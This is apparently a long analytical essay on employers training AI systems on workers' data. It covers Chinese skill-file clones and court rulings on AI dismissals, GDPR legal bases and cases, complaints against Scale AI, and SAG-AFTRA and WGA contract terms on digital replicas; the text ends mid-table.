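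More than 10,000 GitHub users starred the program within five days. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that Zhou had wanted to preserve his team's knowledge and was uncomfortable when people used the program for "refining colleagues" instead. The person in the file does not have to take part in making it, or even know about it.

In the best-known workplace example, a gaming and media company in Shandong province built an agent from a departed human-resources specialist's chat logs, documents and working habits. The agent answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets, though a colleague called it "a bit dumb". City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that the specialist had agreed to this and found it "kind of fun".

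If that account is right, the specialist's consent may be about as free as consent gets at work, because someone who has resigned no longer has a job to lose, although they may still want a reference. But Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* attributes the statement about consent to an anonymous source at the company, and none of these accounts mentions any payment. The chat logs also include colleagues' messages, and the specialist could not consent on their behalf.

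Before he left Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, an engineer built an agent to take over his work. AsiaNews' *Work and AI* (2026) calls the handover voluntary, while the full headline of Sixth Tone's *He Quit Baidu* says he "had to" do it. Both may be accurate. A worker named Wei told Sixth Tone that building skills "isn't mandatory", but that "whether you do it affects promotion prospects".

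That matches the last row of the table, and the penalty can grow even if nobody in charge intends it. Xue, who works for a finance company in Sichuan, said his employer encouraged staff in late March to create skills for a shared collection. One colleague soon uploaded more than ten, and the others felt they had to keep up. Anyone could still decline to upload, but declining looked worse with each upload. Sharing the files also meant other departments could absorb work that had belonged to one person or team.

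Some workers responded by making their own tools. Within a week of colleague.skill's success, a developer released one usually called *anti-distill*. It rewrites a document an employer has asked for, replacing the useful parts with what Caixin translates as "correct but useless nonsense". The worker keeps the original. Another tool, *keep-a-hand*, helps people work out which of their skills are hardest to replace, so they can hand over standard procedures and hold back the rest.

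Qian and Yu observe that workers whose experience goes into these files often can neither refuse nor share in the benefits. Workers can use the tools to refuse privately by producing a deliberately useless document. An employer who finds out may treat this as misconduct, whereas an open refusal would at least have been honest.

### What Chinese lawyers and courts have said

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer use personal information without consent when it needs the information to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. When the employer does need consent, that consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed.

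Song Xiaoran, a Beijing lawyer, told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal staff management and therefore needs explicit authorisation. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, says in Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) that a company can claim work products but needs consent to train on personal chat logs, emails or behavioural data. Fu Jian, director of a Henan law firm, warned that training on such records without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. That is the maximum for especially serious offences involving personal information, so an ordinary manager who makes a skill file is unlikely to face it.

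These are opinions that lawyers gave to journalists, and courts may disagree. You's distinction is also hard to apply to real records. If a programmer explains in a work chat why a colleague's code is unsafe, the message is both a work product and a sample of how the programmer thinks.

A right to refuse also does little for people who cannot find out what their employer did, and Caixin's legal experts consider evidence the biggest obstacle. Li Yao, a former video editor, found after she resigned that her old company's advertisements were using a clone of her voice without her consent. She could at least recognise her voice. She now spends her evenings finding and reporting the advertisements, but new ones soon replace those the platforms delete.

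Chinese courts have ruled on the related question of whether an employer may dismiss people or cut their pay because AI can do the work. Chinese law allows dismissal when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to perform, and companies have argued that AI is such a change.

A technology company in Hangzhou automated an employee's job, offered him another at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The company lost at arbitration, sued in August 2025 and later appealed. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the intermediate court held that a major change usually means something like a relocation or a merger, and that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable reassignment. The award was 261,000 yuan, a little over ten months of his old pay. In a separate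 statement about the case, quoted by Fortune (2026), the court said that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their salaries because of technological progress.

Caixin (2026) describes a Beijing case with the same outcome for a worker who lost a manual data job to AI. The company had chosen to automate, so it could not call the change unforeseeable. In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published a similar ruling about a graphic designer dismissed after more than three years. His employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, and the intermediate court upheld an order to pay 35,000 more. The judge wrote that "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees" (quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026).

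Caixin describes the Hangzhou ruling as a key precedent, but precedent does not bind Chinese courts as it does American ones, and a local court's published cases carry less weight than those the Supreme People's Court selects. The published accounts also do not suggest that any of these workers had trained the system that replaced them. The rulings therefore do not settle whether an employee may refuse to be recorded.

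Legal protections affect how much is at stake when a worker decides whether to be recorded. A worker who agrees in Hangzhou has some protection if the resulting system takes over the job, while an American worker without a contract or a union usually has much less. But an employer may still think replacing the worker is worth the money if it expects to save more on wages than it has to pay out. The Guangzhou designer received 76,000 yuan in all.

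### Head cameras in India

Training robots to fold, stitch or pack requires recordings of hands rather than screens, and a camera on a worker's head is a cheap way to get them. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2025 that staff of Objectways, a data company, were repeatedly folding towels in Karur, in southern India, with cameras strapped to their foreheads to produce training material for robots.

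Those workers had taken jobs making recordings. In the table's terms, they are like applicants and had an offer, though a shortage of other local jobs might make it hard to turn down.

A machinist hired to sew shirts in an ordinary garment factory would be in a different position if a supervisor handed her the same camera halfway through a shift. A bonus for wearing it would be an offer only if she could refuse and keep her place on the line, her usual shifts and her usual pay. If the factory would pay the bonus only if everyone on the line took part, her colleagues would have a reason to press her to agree, even if the manager threatened nobody. Whether any bonus could make up for the loss of the trade is a separate question about payment. Even if she refused, a camera worn by the woman at the next machine might film her too.

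### What unwilling people hand over

Employers also have a practical reason to care about consent, since people who resent being recorded may give worse data. Bosworth gave a related reason for loosening Meta's rules. In TNW's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he says the programme was gathering too much similar data, and that "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing". Meta could therefore let people opt out without losing much useful data.

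His account of the timing is hard to reconcile with the reporting. He said that expanded opt-outs, including an "infinite pause", came a couple of weeks after the launch, but the memo in June offered pauses of 30 minutes at a time. The technical point is still plausible. If the thousandth recording of someone opening a dropdown menu adds almost nothing, the company loses little by excusing the person who would have made it. It loses more if the people who refuse do unusual work, since their recordings add variety. Zuckerberg's reason for recording employees was that they are very good at their jobs, and the best engineers can also leave most easily.

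How much damage an unwilling worker can do depends on the kind of recording. Keystrokes are hard to fake for long, because the person still has to finish the day's work. Skill files are much easier to spoil, since the worker writes them or supplies the documents, and a manager may not notice that important parts are missing. At Xue's company, some of the files that staff uploaded in a hurry were rarely used. Judgments may be the easiest to spoil. A rater who has stopped caring can click the left-hand answer every time, and one who wants to do harm can choose the worse answer rarely enough to escape notice.

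Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Posts about anti-distill drew more than 4 million views, but viewers may never have used it, and a worker who used it successfully would have no reason to tell anyone. The argument also depends on workers knowing what the recordings are for. Ruth probably corrected the drafts as well as she could because she thought she was helping to test an assistant. If she had known about the layoffs, she might have let through a few replies that would lose a sale. An employer that cares only about the quality of the data can avoid that either by giving staff a real choice or by telling them nothing.

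## Training without consent under data-protection law

European data-protection law often lets an employer train a system on recordings of its staff without asking their permission, though it must give them some information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal bases for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or someone else.

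Most of these do not fit a private company that wants to train an AI system. A contract, for example, covers only what the company needs to carry it out. Ruth's employer needed her bank details to pay her, but it could employ her for eight years without building a sales system from her calls. That usually leaves consent and legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, through which the national regulators act together, stresses in Opinion 28/2024 that the law does not rank one basis above another (EDPB, 2024).

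### Why employers seldom rely on consent

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and its preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power than the other. In 2020 guidelines, the regulators said they consider employees' consent a problem in most cases, because staff are unlikely to refuse an employer without fearing the consequences.

They allowed exceptions. In their example, an employer asks office staff who sit in view of a visiting film crew's camera whether they agree to appear. Their consent can be valid if anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Under German law, an employee's consent is more likely to be free if the employee gains something from it or wants the same thing as the employer. These rules come close to the view that consent counts if a worker can refuse without penalty.

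People can also withdraw consent at any time, which gives employers a practical reason not to rely on it. If Ruth's company had relied on consent and she had changed her mind, it would have had to stop using her calls from then on.

Regulators distrust employees' consent because employers can press for it. The odd result is that employers turn to legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require them to ask. Employees still have some protection, because this basis comes with conditions that a signature cannot remove, and an employer with signed consent forms could still fail to meet them.

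### The legitimate-interests test

A company has to pass three steps, and should work through them and record its reasoning before it starts.

The employer's interest in the training must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example of an interest that may qualify. Making money can qualify too, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors for payment. An employer's wish to cut wage costs would therefore probably pass, although "improving our products" might be too vague.

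**Necessity.** The use must actually serve the interest, and no less intrusive way may exist that would serve it equally well. A company fails this test if it could reach the same goal with a model that uses no personal data. If it needs some personal data, it must still justify the amount.

In the tennis case, the Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have told its members first and asked whether they agreed. The EDPB cites this point when it says that the less intrusive options may depend on whether a company deals with people directly. A sales manager, for instance, can ask a team of 30 in an afternoon. The necessity step may therefore lead an employer back to asking its staff, even though their answers might not count as valid consent. The sensible solution is to treat the question as an offer to opt out and keep legitimate interests as the legal basis.

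**Balancing.** The company's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB's opinion asks regulators to consider:

- what those people stand to gain or lose, including control over their data, money and fundamental rights;
- how private the data are, with financial and location data among the more serious kinds;
- how much data the company uses, how many people it affects, whether they are vulnerable and how they are related to the company;
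- what further consequences may follow, and how likely they are;
- whether people could reasonably have expected the use;
- what the company does to reduce the impact.

A company can't create a reasonable expectation simply by adding a line to its privacy policy. The EDPB says that even full compliance with the duty to inform people is not enough in itself, though leaving information out can count against the company. Safeguards that the law already requires don't count in its favor, but further measures can, such as replacing names with invented ones, waiting between collecting the data and using them so that people have time to act, or offering an unconditional opt-out from the start.

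People also have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This is weaker than a right to refuse consent, because the person has to find out about the use, take the first step and, unless the company offers an unconditional opt-out, risk having the objection rejected.

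The test's main weakness is that the company wanting the data applies it first. A regulator may review the reasoning years later, usually because somebody complained, and complaints about workplaces are rare. Bavaria had fewer than five per 100,000 workers in 2024.

### When an old recording can serve a new purpose

A company with a legal basis must still follow *purpose limitation*. It must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule matters most for archives like the one held by Ruth's employer, which began recording calls years before it thought of an AI system.

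The GDPR lists five things to consider in deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one: the connection between the two purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the effects on the people concerned, and any safeguards. If a shop uses its stored delivery addresses to recall a dangerous heater, the new use is closely connected with the old one and helps the customers. Selling the same addresses to an insurer would be much harder to defend.

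This comparison does not help a company that originally relied on consent, which normally has to ask for consent again. The law presumes that scientific research and statistics are compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. A supplier might therefore describe its work as research, but that label alone does not qualify a commercial sales system for the presumption.

Even if training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, it may also need a separate legal basis. The preamble to the GDPR suggests that a compatible use does not need one, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne took the view in 2025 that the compatibility rule does not itself permit any processing. A cautious company would check both that the use is compatible and that it has its own legal basis.

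The detail required in a stated purpose depends on what the company already knows. The EDPB accepts that a developer may not know every use of a model, but expects the developer to describe the type of model, its intended capabilities and any context that is already clear. A company that has commissioned a system to sell broadband by phone can therefore state a more specific purpose than "AI development".

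The company must also tell people about a new purpose before it uses their data for it. When a company collects data directly from someone on the basis of a legitimate interest, the GDPR requires it to state that interest at the time. In January 2025, in a case about a French railway company that required customers to give their titles, the Court of Justice held that a company could not rely on a legitimate interest it had failed to state when it collected the data.

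A strict reading of the railway ruling might bar any use a company thought of later. That would leave little point in the rule requiring notice of new purposes, so courts are more likely to accept reuse that follows a proper notice. Either reading counts against Ruth's employer, because it gave her no proper notice.

European law therefore requires part of the notice she should have received. The company would have had to tell her the new purpose, its legitimate interest and her right to object. But the GDPR does not expressly require the sentence about needing fewer people, which mattered most to her. She would have to argue that leaving it out was unfair or misleading.

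### Meta's public posts

A German court has applied the test to AI training in some detail. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI model on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, including comments and photographs, and on their conversations with its AI. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against the use of the public posts, and the court refused on 23 May.

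The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. The association argued that anonymised or synthetic data would be enough, and that Meta had to justify every item. The judges saw no alternative that would reliably work as well, and declined to set a standard that no developer could meet.

The posts were already public and search engines could find them, which helped Meta in the balancing. Users also had about six weeks to make their posts private or object to the training. Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details, though nobody claimed that these steps made the data anonymous.

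According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court found that users could expect AI training from Meta's announcement of June 2024, which gave 26 June as the starting date. It could not find that they had expected it when they posted anything earlier. Even so, it allowed Meta to use the older posts, largely because users could still object. It acknowledged that the option to object did not help people who appeared in somebody else's posts.

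This could reassure an employer somewhat, because people's surprise was not decisive. But Meta had announced its plan and let people opt out, while Ruth's company did neither, and her calls were never public.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling* describes the judgment as final for the expedited procedure, but it is still a preliminary assessment. The judges decided only what was more likely than not on limited evidence, and they could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. One such question was whether the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, barred the training. The judges thought the rules did not bar it, at least until an affected person asked Meta to remove the data, but accepted that the question might need to be referred in a full trial.

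### OpenAI in Italy and Canada

Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not properly informed them. The fine also covered failings unrelated to training, including an unreported data breach and a lack of age checks.

A court in Rome reversed the decision in March 2026, so the fine no longer supports an argument that OpenAI trained its models unlawfully. But the reversal does not establish that such training is lawful in general, or permit other companies to train models on their own staff's data. A later court would still have to apply the three steps to the facts of its case.

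Canada's federal privacy law for businesses requires consent unless a listed exception applies, and has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. The federal commissioner and three provincial regulators investigated OpenAI and issued their findings in 2026. A central question was whether the company had valid consent to collect and use personal information through ChatGPT. This investigation and the Italian case both covered training, but neither concerned an employer using its workers' recordings. A Canadian finding about consent is also a limited guide to European law, because a company in Europe can have a legal basis without consent.

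### A Hungarian bank's recorded calls

Ruth's calls are more like those in a case that did not involve training. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using AI to analyse recorded customer-service calls. The software searched for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state, then ranked the calls so that staff could ring dissatisfied customers back.

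The bank relied on legitimate interests, such as keeping customers and working more efficiently. It had told callers about the recording but not about the emotional analysis. The regulator found that the bank had not properly weighed callers' interests against its own, and held that only free and informed consent could justify this kind of analysis.

That holding concerned software that judges people's emotions from their voices, so a regulator would not necessarily require consent for a tool that searches transcripts for the word "refund". But the case does show that permission to record a call does not necessarily cover what a machine later extracts from it, and Ruth could use that point.

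The EU's AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025. The British government has launched a consultation on whether workplace monitoring needs further regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). Rules of this kind cover how employers monitor workers, and an employer could comply with them fully while training a worker's replacement on that worker's calls.

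### The complaints against Scale AI

The distinction between training and monitoring also matters for a dispute about people paid to train AI. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, against Scale AI, an American company that runs the platform Outlier. Outlier's workers write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb alleges that the company collects huge amounts of personal data about them and forces them through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money.

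noyb alleges that advertising trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while trainers worked, that a verification firm repeatedly checked their identity, and that Scale AI did not answer their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported on them.

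None of the three grievances is about training on the workers' answers. But the company's defence, like an employee's signature, leaves open whether the workers agreed freely. Outlier treats them as independent contractors, and a regulator will have to decide that question if they can earn money there only by accepting the checks. The complaint about unanswered requests may matter most to other contributors, since requesting a copy of their data is one of the few ways they can find out what a company holds without suing it.

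### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and running AI systems, except where another law expressly requires consent. Companies would still have to balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and still needs approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

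For a company like Ruth's employer, the proposal would confirm what the regulators and the Cologne court already accept. It could help Ruth by giving people an unconditional right to object, so she would no longer need to explain her situation or overcome the company's reasons for continuing. But it would not specify how much weight a court should give her job.

### Two uses of the same calls

Suppose Ruth works in the EU and her company is considering two projects. The first would use transcripts of old calls to improve a search tool that finds answers for staff while they talk to customers. The second would use the recordings to build an agent that takes the calls itself, in voices cloned from the team.

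| Question | Search tool | Agent with the staff's voices |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lawful interest? | Yes, faster answers | Yes, cheaper sales |
| Does the company need these data? | Transcripts without names would probably do | Perhaps the sales conversations, but hardly the voices |
| Does the use fit "training and quality purposes"? | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Would staff have expected it? | Possibly | No |
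| What could it do to them? | Make the work easier, and perhaps reduce hiring | Imitate them and take over their work |
| Can the company go ahead without consent? | Probably, with notice and a right to object | Probably not with cloned voices, and doubtfully without them |

The search tool would probably pass. The company could remove names, account numbers and the audio, which would also protect the customers, whose personal data are in the calls. At the Cologne hearing, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner distinguished AI that only improves an existing service from a model that can operate on its own. People are more likely to expect the first. If the tool later allowed the company to employ fewer staff, the balance would become less favourable, but the company would still be using the calls for something close to their original purpose.

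Cloning Ruth's voice for the agent is hard to justify as necessary, even leaving aside job losses, because the company can buy a stock voice or pay a willing speaker. If the company cloned her voice anyway, the GDPR would continue to apply to the finished model, because the EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice cannot count as anonymous. Ruth would then have a claim about the model itself as well as the recordings used to train it.

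Her employer's conduct falls between the two projects. The agent speaks in a stock voice, and the supplier took sales techniques from 40 calls for its playbook. The supplier may well have needed real sales conversations for that. The company's position is weaker on expectations, because she would naturally have taken "training" in her contract to mean training people, and weaker still on notice. She could therefore have a good case without showing that losing her job matters under data-protection law.

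### Whether a lost livelihood counts

Some authority supports taking the person's loss of work into account. The EDPB counts financial interests among the relevant ones and says that AI may affect the right to engage in work, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. It also tells regulators to consider further consequences case by case. The GDPR's preamble mentions financial loss and "significant economic or social disadvantage" among the harms that data use can cause.

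The EDPB's example for the right to work is software that screens job applications, and its example for financial interests is people who earn money by using an AI model. The EDPB never discusses a worker whose own data train a replacement. Its list is open-ended, so it does not exclude such a worker, but it gives a regulator little guidance on the case.

An employer could draw a better argument from the Cologne judgment. The judges considered only the effects of the training itself, not harm the finished AI might do later, such as spreading disinformation. They thought such harm was not yet foreseeable enough and that people could bring separate claims over it. An employer could say the same about redundancies, which employment law already governs.

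That reasoning is much less convincing when the employer has planned the redundancies. Meta was building a general assistant with many possible uses, whereas Ruth's company was building a system to do her team's work. If the company relies on savings on wages as its interest, it can hardly call the lost wages too remote to weigh against that interest. No European court or regulator appears to have decided the point.

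A more serious objection is that data-protection law is meant to protect people from misuse of their data, not to guarantee them a job. The company could have automated sales with recordings bought from another firm, and Ruth would still have lost her job. Her own 12 calls were also easy to replace. On this view, she lost her job because of automation, and the use of her calls was incidental.

The objection is right that a lost job should not decide the matter alone. If it did, an employer would always need consent to use work records to make a job more efficient. But the balancing test covers the consequences of a particular use of data, including how many people it affects. A regulator can therefore consider the team's calls together, and ask how much the project depended on them and how it was likely to affect the team. The loss should weigh heavily where the company uses people's recordings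 to automate their own jobs, and much less where it adds a few calls to a general model's training data.

Even then, the protection would cover only people whose data was used. Ruth could object to the use of her calls, and might claim compensation if she could prove that unlawful use had caused her loss. A colleague who lost the same job on the same day, but whose calls the company never gave to the supplier, would have no such claim.

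## Collective agreements for actors, writers and directors

A union could have bargained for both Ruth and the colleague who lost her job even though she had supplied no calls. This would have been *collective consent*, in which a union negotiates permission for a whole group and sets the terms on which individuals may then agree. American actors, writers and directors have some of the most detailed contracts of this kind.

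### What one person's licence costs the others

Suppose ten voice actors share 400 narration jobs a year at $500 a job. Each does 40 jobs and earns $20,000. A studio then offers one of them, Ana, $30,000 a year to use a replica of her voice for 200 of the jobs. The ten actors would share the other 200 equally.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $40,000 | +$20,000 |
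| Each of the other nine | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| All ten together | $200,000 | $130,000 | −$70,000 |

Ana knows what she is signing and nobody has pressured her, so there is nothing wrong with her consent. But nobody asked the other nine, who together lose $90,000.

The actors do even worse if the studio would accept any one of their voices. Ana may suspect that if she refuses, the studio will go to Ben. Refusing would then leave her with $10,000, while signing for $1,000 would leave her with $11,000. Ben and the others can reason the same way, until they have bid the price of a replica down to almost nothing. At that price, all ten would prefer that nobody signed, but none of them can ensure that alone.

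The example shows that Ana's consent is no evidence that the people who bear the loss accept it. It doesn't prove that replicas do more harm than good overall, because the studio saves the $70,000 that the actors lose and may use it to make more audiobooks. An economist might call this ordinary competition, since Ana would also take work from the others if she charged less. Labour law, however, has long let employees agree on minimum pay so that they don't have to undercut each other, and a minimum price for replicas extends the same idea. Freelancers have less room to do this, because independent contractors in the United States can break competition law by fixing prices together.

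Ana, however, wants to sell. She may be ill, close to retirement, or getting so little work that a replica is her best chance of an income. An American union bargains for everyone in the group it represents, including those who voted against the contract. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also forbids its members to license a replica for work that no union contract covers (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Members do not always like the deals it makes. After the union agreed terms with Replica Studios, a company that licenses AI voices, several voice actors expressed concerns about those terms and how the union had reached them, Anime News Network reported.

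The contracts partly address Ana's case, because they mostly set a minimum price for using her replica and leave the decision to her. If the minimum were $500 a job, the studio would owe her $100,000 for the 200 jobs and would save nothing on fees. It would use her replica mainly for things she could not do in person, and the others would keep most of their work. But the minimum protects them only if it deters the studio. If the studio pays it and uses the replica anyway, Ana gets all the money. The minimum also does not bind a company that has never signed a contract with the union.

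### The 2023 contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA both went on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. AI was a major issue in both disputes.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the rules writers won on how studios may use AI-written material. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. If it gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay to improve, it must treat her as the script's first writer and cannot pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, which removes one way of saving money with AI. These rules do not stop a studio from training a system on her earlier scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that its contract or some other law forbids such training.

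Actors won consent rules for digital replicas in a contract that took effect on 9 November 2023. It distinguishes an *employment-based* replica, which a producer makes from someone it has hired for a production, from an *independently created* one, such as a replica that an actor commissions and licenses to studios. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024) explains that a producer must give at least 48 hours' notice before scanning an actor, or ask at the time of hiring if that is later. The producer must also give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way.

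The employer still owns the replica, and SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* describes the consent requirement as an exception to the rights the employer would otherwise have under copyright law. The union holds that older clauses letting a producer use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice" are void, but acknowledged that no arbitrator had ruled on them.

Many members had wanted a ban on AI training. The union told them that it could not get one in that round of bargaining, and that neither the writers nor the directors had won a requirement for consent to training. It also said that federal labour law limits what a union can insist on. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can refuse to discuss other subjects, and it was unclear which category AI training fell into.

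### Commercials and video games

Advertisers agreed to more in their contract with SAG-AFTRA (2025), which runs until March 2028. They must pay an actor at least one and a half session fees for each commercial that uses the actor's replica for a performance, unless the actor's pay already covers it. A session fee is the basic payment for a day's recording or filming. Advertisers also owe the fees they would have paid for showing the commercial if the actor had appeared in person. They must delete every copy of the replica when their right to keep it ends.

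The contract also gives an example of a "reasonably specific description", a phrase that California's replica statute leaves undefined. In the example, an actor agrees that a replica may show their character floating, to represent the lightness of a yogurt. The advertiser may then show the character on a magic carpet, but must ask again before showing the same character meditating on a mountain. This standard seems sensible because the actor has agreed to an idea and knows which product it will sell, and the advertiser can still change the details.

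Synthetic performers resemble nobody in particular, so there is no individual to ask for consent. The contract forbids advertisers to use them "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that puts a synthetic performer beside at least one human actor must pay the union's health and pension plans one and a half session fees, plus any fees a human would have earned from later showings. This money goes to the group that loses the work, unlike the payment for Ana's replica.

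If every performer in the commercial is synthetic, however, the advertiser and the union only have to negotiate over the contribution, "if any". Replacing all three actors in a commercial might therefore cost less than replacing one of them, which has a fixed price.

Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 (Kim, 2025, *Screen Actors Guild Reaches Tentative Deal With Video Game Firms*). They approved a new contract in July 2025, with 95 per cent in favour. The contract lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. In the talks, employers wanted performers who suspended consent to repay part of their fee (SAG-AFTRA, 2025, *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025*). The union objected that its members would have to pay to avoid breaking their own strike.

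The games contract sets pay for a replica's voice by the line, counting about ten words as a line (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*). A replica that generates its dialogue live during play costs seven and a half times the minimum rate (GamesBeat, *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*). Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the payment. Employers had told the union that they lose track of many performances during development, which gave it good reason to want such a report.

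These rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the contract does not clearly define the phrase, and that a performance that fails the test appears to be exempt. A company could use an actor's recordings to generate a voice, alter it until nobody could tell whose it was, and argue that it did not have to ask or pay the actor.

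### Replicas in the 2026 actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA and the film and television studios reached a tentative deal on 2 May 2026, this time without a strike. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the contract's AI terms.

Studios no longer need to scan an actor to make a replica, because they can build one from footage shot for the film. The union's earlier guidance described an employment-based replica as one made with the actor's participation, "such as through being scanned", so a studio might have argued that a replica built from footage did not count. The new contract makes clear that a replica built from footage does count, and that the actor has the same rights over it as over a scanned one.

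A producer who wants to scan an actor must now have an "articulable business reason" but need not volunteer it. The producer still has to describe the intended use, so the actor should learn what the replica will do on screen. But unless somebody asks, the producer can leave out a plan to hire the actor for fewer days next season, even though knowing about it might change the actor's answer.

The 2023 contract let a producer use a replica, without the actor's consent, to make the actor appear to speak another language. The new contract requires consent, but only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. If an American actor consents, the replica may take the job of a dubbing actor in Berlin, who does not belong to the union and has no say under its contract. Bargaining for one group can leave another in the position of Ana's colleagues.

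Under the earlier contract, a producer could use a striking actor's replica if the actor had consented before the strike began, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*. Producers may no longer use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. They can presumably still make the small alterations that never needed consent.

Producers must limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing, including arbitration. Without this rule, a producer could sell its replicas to a company with no money, and an actor who won a claim against that company would collect nothing.

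Payment for an independently created replica used to be whatever its owner could negotiate. It is now at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a human performance would have earned them. This mainly helps actors with little bargaining power, since stars could already ask for more.

### The "Tilly tax" and the test that replaced it

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated "actress" whose creators introduced her in 2025, to loud protest from human actors. People expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that any production using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called this "Tilly tax" a nonstarter, because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and did not want to set terms for something hypothetical. Advertisers had accepted a similar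 payment a year earlier.

In the contract, the studios declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer (a "Synthetic") in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain with it. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which can exceed what a human actor would have earned.

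The value must also be significant compared with what a digital replica could do. No actor can safely fall from a burning tower, for example, but a replica of an actor can, and the actor would have to consent and would normally be paid. The danger of a scene alone would therefore not justify using a Synthetic. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, suggested that a producer might have a better case if the character were itself artificial.

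The contract does not define "significant additional value", and the hardest question may be whether saving money counts. Value "to the motion picture" suggests something the audience would notice. But a producer could argue that the savings paid for better effects, or that the film would not have been made without them. The advertisers' contract is clearer because it explicitly rules out saving money as a main reason.

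Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and argues that the uncertainty itself will deter producers. That is plausible for a studio that has already booked its stages and crew, but the deterrent would weaken if studios learned from a few rulings which uses were safe. The union expects the language to confine Synthetics to a handful of unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but that depends on how arbitrators read an undefined phrase.

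Members approved the contract by 91.4 per cent on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, Screen Daily reported, so about 18 per cent of those eligible voted for it. The writers' 2026 contract won 90 per cent of 4,738 votes from a membership of more than 11,000, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. About 9,000 had voted in 2023. Many of those who did not vote may have been content, and voting against a contract carries far less risk than publicly defying an employer. Even so, a member who would have preferred to sell a replica on other terms must accept those that a small minority approved.

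### What the training clauses cover

Replica rules deal with what comes out of an AI system. The rules on what goes in are much thinner, except in commercials.

| Contract | Consent to training | Notice | Right to discuss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, film and TV (2026) | No | To the union, for some paid licences | Yes, on request | None required |
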